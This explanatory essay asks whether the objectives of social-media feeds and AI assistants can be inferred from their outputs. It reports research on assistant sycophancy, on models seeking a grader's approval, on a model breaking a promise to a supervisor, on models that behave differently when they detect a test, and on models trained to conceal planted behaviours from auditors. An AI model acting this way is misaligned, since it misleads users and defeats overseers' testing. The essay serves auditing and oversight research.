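Outsiders have sometimes been able to examine a feed's code as well as its behaviour. Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, and X released a major update in 2025. Such access is rare. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, which found only one that had inspected source code directly. That audit concerned news apps.

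Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out the heart of the 2023 version. A neural network predicted the probability pₖ of each kind of response to a tweet, and the ranking score was a weighted sum:

S = Σ wₖpₖ

X's ranking score gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. It also included predicted negative feedback, the term closest to a direct measure of what people wanted. X published its code again in January 2026 and kept this form, but the weights it released in August 2026 reduced a reply's weight to 5.

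Anyone can learn far more from the published score than from an engagement log. The score that ordered candidate tweets consisted of predicted responses, with no separate estimate of whether a tweet would benefit the reader. An observer could therefore rule out a need-serving feed in the strict sense, unless some component outside the published score served those needs.

The published code has too many gaps to rule this out. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline, traced each decision in the 2025 code back to the component that produced it, and sorted the components into four classes.

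| Class | What the code reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation from 0 to 100 |
| II | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow (0.75 by default) |
| III | That X calls a service, and what it returns | Labels that the language model Grok attaches to posts |
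| IV | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" content |

The components that decide which posts X filters out and how it ranks the rest were in classes III and IV. In 13 places, tracing the code led to a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't released. Grok's growing role makes the system even harder to audit, because its instructions and weights are not public. The release also contained old, unused code, including 36 references to settings that an auditor could easily have mistaken for further gaps. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

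When X first published the code, it said outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer's findings make that claim hard to accept for the 2025 release, though the weights X published in 2026 provide part of the missing information.

### Had outsiders guessed correctly?

Twitter's 2023 code release makes it possible to compare what outsiders had inferred with what the company disclosed. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) examined tweets from 14 January to 7 February that year, before the release. The algorithm gave tweets with no likes 88% less exposure than they would have had without it, and exposure depended more on the rate of likes and replies than on retweets or quotes.

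This was broadly right, since the feed did favour tweets that drew engagement, and replies did count for a lot. But the audit did not show that a reply was worth 27 times as much as a like, because an outsider sees the effect of a weight multiplied by a probability. If an estimated 5% of readers will like a tweet and 0.2% will reply, the likes add 0.025 to its score and the replies add 0.027, so the two seem about equally important. Low exposure may also explain some of the 88%, because a tweet that few people see is more likely to end up with no likes.

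For TikTok, the comparison is less exact. According to Milli and colleagues, a December 2021 press report said that its algorithm predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it. The *Wall Street Journal* had earlier run automated accounts, and their results pointed to watch time as a strong signal. Another study with such accounts found that follows had the most influence, then likes. In the donated histories, watching ranked below both follows and likes. Each method identified signals that plausibly matter, but the rankings differed, and none of the methods could show how much each prediction counted in the final score.

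Outsiders have therefore been fairly good at detecting that a feed responds to engagement but poor at recovering its ranking formula. This fits the theory, since feeds with quite different objectives can respond to engagement in the same way.

### What the weights don't explain

The code also doesn't record why Twitter valued a reply at 13.5. Li and Gao suppose that Twitter saw replies as a better sign of quality because they take effort. If so, Twitter was at worst mistaken about what replies indicate. But replies also give other people something to read and bring the author back to see them, so a company interested only in engagement would have reason enough to value them too. Either explanation could produce the same number. The cut to 5 in 2026 is just as ambiguous, because X might have learned that replies are a poor sign of value or might have changed its commercial priorities.

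Li and Gao's analysis depends on interpreting replies and quotes as thoughtful, and likes and retweets as instant reactions. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts linking to unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. The advantage did shrink, with no loss of engagement, when a post's likes could count fully only if the post was also likely to draw replies or quotes. This is a promising way to limit misinformation but a doubtful measure of what people need, because they also take the trouble to reply to things that make them furious and that they would rather not have seen.

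Internal documents could show why a company chose a weight, which code can't. A memo in which engineers argued that replies show satisfaction would support the view that the company was mistaken. If a memo instead showed that they kept the weight to protect usage, despite surveys showing that people regretted those conversations, it would suggest that the company was pursuing the proxy. The European Commission had internal documents in its TikTok investigation, but its case doesn't depend on what the feed was meant to achieve.

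The EU's Digital Services Act could give more people this kind of access. As Bekavac and Mayer explain, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. They must also offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling, which auditors can use as a comparison, like the chronological list in the Twitter study. Regulators can demand an explanation of a system's design and logic. Approved researchers can request non-public data needed to study systemic risks. The Act doesn't mention source code, but it doesn't exclude code from these requests.

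Before asking for code, researchers with this right might do better to ask for a log of the candidates that the feed considered, with their scores and the probability of showing each. This would address several of the gaps that make reward inference so unreliable. If the platform also runs satisfaction surveys, researchers could compare the scores with the answers and look for items that the feed ranked highly but people said they didn't want. If it doesn't, researchers would have to survey its users themselves, as the Twitter study did.

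## Can the objective of an AI assistant be inferred from its outputs?

X could publish the weights in its ranking score, but none of the billions of numbers in an AI assistant's neural network is the weight on approval or on benefit to the user. The developer knows which reward it used in training, but the trained model may have learned to pursue something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program rewarded in training for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An observer who knows the training reward therefore still has to find out what the assistant learned to pursue.

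For assistants, the usual proxies are approval and continued use. Continued use is a doubtful sign of benefit. As Lange points out, people share information with an assistant, build up a history with it and sometimes become attached to it, so some may stay because leaving would mean starting again.

Rewarding an assistant for approval can encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Suppose a man asks an assistant about his plan to open a café, and it replies that the plan is excellent. The reply is honest and useful if the plan is excellent and flattery if it isn't, but a reader who knows nothing about cafés can't tell which it is.

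Comparing an assistant's replies to different versions of the same situation can establish that it flatters people. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used several published tests that do this. One describes the same quarrel from both sides and checks whether the assistant tells each person they are in the right. Another asks for feedback on the same piece of work but changes whether the user claims to have written it. These tests can't establish whether the assistant is pursuing approval or mistaking approval for benefit.

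### Do people approve of what helps them?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment" in real conversations with an AI assistant. They define this as a user ending up with false beliefs, or with value judgements or actions that don't fit the user's own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that colleagues are spying on him, or write all of someone's romantic messages. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

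Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude in December 2025, or about one in 1,300. The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and compared the share of thumbs-up with the average.

| What the rating model found | Share of thumbs-up |
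|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a judgement or taken an action against their own values | Well below average |

The bottom row probably differs because its signs include expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent a message the assistant wrote. Someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false. If this explanation is right, approval reflects the harm users notice, and an assistant trained on approval would learn to avoid only that harm.

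The comparison has weaknesses. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who seek agreement may give high ratings whatever the assistant says. There is also no record of how the same users would have rated a different reply.

Naveed and Fain avoided these problems by assigning people to assistants at random. They gave one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions and tested how often it still answered correctly after a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer.

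| Instructions | Agreed with users' stated views | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these versions or a more mildly flattering one, and another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version significantly lower than the others for respect and satisfaction. But it is hard to argue that people who used the other versions lost much, because the finished emails didn't differ significantly in quality when a second language model graded them without being told which version had been used. An email about the wrong pair of headphones may be too easy a task for accuracy to matter.

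The flattering versions were also rated no higher than the one with no instructions. Extra flattery may therefore bring a company little extra approval, at least when the standard model already agrees with people most of the time.

Other experiments measure outcomes closer to continued use or to harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say they did so because it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested advice about personal conflicts in two experiments with 1,604 people.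 About half read about a conflict in which human readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, then saw a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the human readers. The remaining 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant in a live chat. Flattering advice made people less inclined to make amends.

Companies often train a *preference model* to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then use its score as the reward when training an assistant. They don't usually train assistants on raw thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies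 in general. So this training signal was better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage disempowering replies.

### Recovering a reward from pairs of replies

All of this concerns what approval rewards. To find out what a particular model is optimising for, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply inverse reinforcement learning to its outputs. They tested the method on models whose objective they had set themselves:

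1. They took a small language model and trained it to avoid toxic language. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how offensive a text is. They kept the original model as a baseline.
2. They gave both models the same prompts and collected a short continuation from each, about 20 tokens (word fragments) long. In each pair, they treated the trained model's text as the preferred one.
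3. They converted each text o into a list of numbers, φ(o), taken from the language model's internal representation of the text. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, R(o) = θ·φ(o), and set out to find the weights θ.
4. They assumed that a larger difference in reward makes a preference more likely:

   P(trained model's text preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−α × difference in reward))

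With α = 1, a difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. The analysis started with a *prior*, a bell curve centred on zero for every weight, and used the pairs to update it to a *posterior*, which gives a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single answer. It split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The posterior narrowed in every round, and the inferred reward ranked the pairs more accurately. Its scores also separated toxic from non-toxic texts, with the two groups' averages 1.3 standard deviations apart for a model with one billion parameters and 1.8 apart for one with eight billion.

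Bou and colleagues then looked for signs that the reward relied on shortcuts. They inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and found that the inferred reward was more uncertain for the resulting texts, as it should be. Uncertainty also rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because, in a linear model, the variance of a text's reward is a weighted sum of its squared features, so it grows with distance from the average text whatever the true objective is.

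The final check was to train the original model again, using the inferred reward in place of the classifier. With the reward from the first round, the model produced broken, evasive text that scored well because it contained nothing toxic. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier did, and the text was fluent.

The method also worked on a reward for helpfulness, though less well. The inferred reward ranked about 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and a model eight times larger hardly improved on this. This result is more relevant to assistants because helpfulness is closer than toxicity to what users need.

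### Why a confident answer can be wrong

The study establishes that when an objective is simple and the auditor has the right kind of data, outputs can reveal a usable approximation to it. But the narrowing posterior is much weaker evidence than it seems, because it would have narrowed with almost any data. Write Δφ for the difference between the two texts on one feature, and p for the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed preference. Each round changes the uncertainty about that feature's weight roughly as follows:

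1/(new variance) = 1/(old variance) + Σ α²p(1 − p)(Δφ)²

No term in the sum can be negative, so the variance falls even if the pairs contradict each other.

Suppose a trained assistant has learned to praise good work and criticise bad work, and an auditor collects 100 pairs, half about good work and half about bad. The trained assistant gives more praise than the baseline when the work is good and less when it is bad. If praise is a single feature that changes by one unit each time, its estimated weight will be zero, and the standard deviation of that estimate will fall from 1 to about 0.2. The auditor would conclude with some confidence that praise doesn't matter to this assistant, although praise determined every reply.

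The reward in *The Alignment Auditor* depends only on the reply and not on the prompt, so it can't represent "praise when deserved". This matters a great deal for flattery but little for toxicity, since an insult is usually offensive whatever came before it.

Another problem arises when approval and benefit rise together in every pair, as with the feed whose engagement and need scores matched perfectly. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, its correct standard deviation never falls below about 0.7, however many pairs the auditor collects. Bou and colleagues use a common approximation that treats the weights as independent. With more pairs, it would report a smaller and smaller standard deviation for each weight, hiding the uncertainty about how the sum divides between approval and benefit, which an auditor looking for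 a proxy needs to see.

Retraining a model with the inferred reward can show that the reward is good enough to reproduce the training in similar conditions. This is useful, but it doesn't identify the original objective, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

An outside observer would also lack two things that Bou and colleagues had: the true reward, which they could check their answer against, and the baseline model, which is needed to form the pairs. Users of a commercial assistant normally see only the finished product. Even with the baseline, the comparison captures everything that training changed, so if training accidentally made an assistant wordier, the inferred reward might favour long replies.

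Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on "failures", the pairs of texts that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Most sensible rewards would rank a pair the same way if one text were full of insults, so that pair rules out few of them. The method adds a correction to the reward, trained only on failures, and requires a bigger gap between the two texts' scores in those pairs. It starts with clear errors and moves on to subtler ones. In the detoxification task, Patel and colleagues found that the method recovered the reward more accurately than standard methods, and that retraining with the recovered reward reduced toxicity nearly as much as retraining with the real one.

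They also prove that the extra constraints always shrink the set of rewards that fit the data. An ordinary pair requires the preferred text to score at least as high as the other, while a failure requires it to score higher by some margin, say 1. A reward that separates the texts by only 0.01 can meet that margin if every weight is multiplied by 100, which changes only the units. The extra constraints therefore rule out only rankings in which the two texts tie. In practice, the method helps training settle on a better reward from the set, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

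### Changing what the model believes

Højmark and colleagues asked whether a model does what its users or developers want or what its *grader* rewards, a narrower question that doesn't require reconstructing a reward function. A grader is any process that scores a model's outputs, whether in training, in a test or in use. When the grader rewards what users want, both kinds of model behave the same way. They therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

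Telling a model in the prompt that its grader prefers something doesn't work reliably. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives examples of models that recognised such a prompt as a test. One concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. So the researchers, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead generated thousands of invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that treat a claim as established fact, and trained the model further on them.

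A single claim would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers style f and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

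gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f).

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows the other party has a negative gap.

This works because the two copies start with the same goals, whatever those are, and differ mainly in what they have learned about the world. Many combinations of goals and beliefs could explain a system's ordinary outputs. The method changes what a system believes without changing its goals, as does the test of showing a system that its proxy fails.

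The researchers applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a training run. The run included no safety training and used *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever the grader scores highly. They began with matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gap changed much less when neither of the conflicting parties was the grader.

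In a later, more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which then turned out to be necessary for its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents claimed | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

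The late copy looks more honest than the early one in the bottom row and much less honest in the top row. An observer who tested the late copy only while it believed honesty was being rewarded would have concluded that training had improved it.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, it failed for the user-pleasing version, which appeared to side slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. They may be right, but an observer looking for flattery would most want to recognise a model that pleases users.

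A harder check used models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that cheating was less deeply ingrained in its version of Kimi.

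The paper lists several limits. The o3 results come from a single training run, and the extra training might change more than the intended belief. A model that shows no gap may not be following the grader, or the documents may have failed to instill the belief. The o3 copies had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the product that people used.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that the approach could measure other tendencies, though they haven't tested it on flattery. One could teach one copy of an assistant that people rate praise more highly but benefit more from criticism, and teach another copy the reverse. A need-serving assistant should criticise in the first case and praise in the second, and an approval-seeking one should do the opposite. An assistant that had merely mistaken approval for benefit should behave like the need-serving one once it learned that the two differ.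 This test would distinguish between hypotheses that no log of ordinary conversations can separate, but it requires the ability to retrain the model.

### When a model can recognise a test

A tester who can't retrain the model has to rely on its answers, and those may depend on whether it detects a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that testing then can't single out an objective. The theorem makes three assumptions:

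- The tester sees only a finite set of conversations.
- The possible objectives include some under which behaviour depends on signs of being tested, such as the wording or layout of a prompt.
- At least two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour throughout the test and to different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, the two objectives give every possible test result the same probability, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. The proof is short because the third assumption, that such a pair of objectives exists, almost immediately implies this conclusion.

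Santos-Grueiro demonstrates that a real model can meet the assumptions. A version of the small model Llama-3.2-3B complies perfectly when a prompt openly signals a test and less reliably when the signal is only implied. The transcripts from Højmark and colleagues suggest that larger models notice such signals without anyone having deliberately trained them to.

The theorem differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's, which applies even if the observer knows what a system would do in every situation. Here the observer could learn more by seeing more situations. A second result in the paper describes how much a test can mislead. If V is the largest difference between testing and real use in the probability of any kind of reply, then

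V ≤ √(2I),

where I measures, in nats, how much information the model's input gives about whether it is being tested. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the best possible guess from the input would be right 60% of the time. I is then about 0.02, so V is at most 0.2. An assistant that flatters people in 10% of test conversations could do so in at most 30% of real ones. If the best guess were right 90% of the time, the limit on V would be 0.86, which is hardly a limit at all.

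### Do logs of ordinary use avoid the problem?

The formula is a reason to analyse real conversations instead of tests. If nothing in a conversation indicates that somebody will study it later, the model can't behave differently in the conversations researchers pick, so I is zero. Logs also contain behaviour that tests are likely to miss. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 47% chance of containing no severe case of the most common kind.

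A log can show what an assistant does in real use, which a test can't guarantee, but it is much less help in showing why. Real conversations come with rating buttons and sometimes automatic monitors, so an assistant that pursues a grader's approval may have as much reason to do so there as in a test. It would then behave the same way in both settings, and wherever approval and benefit coincide, the log would fit a model that pursues either one. Where they diverge, the log usually records only the approval.

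A log also covers only situations that have already occurred. An assistant might behave well with new users but differently with people who have come to depend on it, and a log from its first month would contain few dependent users.

One compromise is to base tests on real conversations. A developer could take a user's request for feedback, change only whether the user claims to have written the work, and compare the replies. The altered conversation would contain few signs of a test, and the comparison would reveal flattery that the original conversation alone couldn't. Outsiders can seldom do this at scale because they don't have the conversations, but people could donate theirs, as TikTok users donated their viewing histories.

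### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Researchers test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and asking the auditors to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, encouraging emotional attachment, deferring to users, and secret loyalty to a country. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

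The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. All versions could chat with the model, and most had one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
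| A helper that has the model write many users' next messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that starts many replies and has the model finish them | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best results came from tools that need no access to the model's internals, but these tools require more control than a chat window gives, so most users couldn't use them. Tools that read or altered the internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models and made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations.

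The auditor reliably found some behaviours just by chatting, including flattery and encouraging attachment, because they appear in ordinary replies. Deference to users was harder to find, perhaps because a model that gives way under pressure may show nothing unusual until somebody applies it. The auditor found deference in 17 of 64 attempts by chatting, and in 41 with records of longer automated test conversations.

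These results are encouraging for detecting proxy-like behaviour from outside. But an auditor who correctly reports that a model flatters people has still not identified what it is optimising for. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models for clinical use, and auditors without access to internals did best on the models that most often put their bias into words (correlation 0.79). A bias that a model acts on without mentioning is therefore likely to be harder to detect.

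*AuditBench* does not show that inside access is of little use. Its auditor was a small model that often failed to use the evidence its tools produced, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". The auditor also had no access to training data. Some of the audited models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and anyone who could read those documents would presumably have found the answer at once.

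Developers' own work suggests that a model's internal activity can reveal information missing from its outputs. Højmark and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was tracking a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Such signs alone don't prove that the model was pursuing the grader's approval, since a model can represent a grader internally without acting on it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is much stronger evidence that the representation was influencing the model's behaviour.
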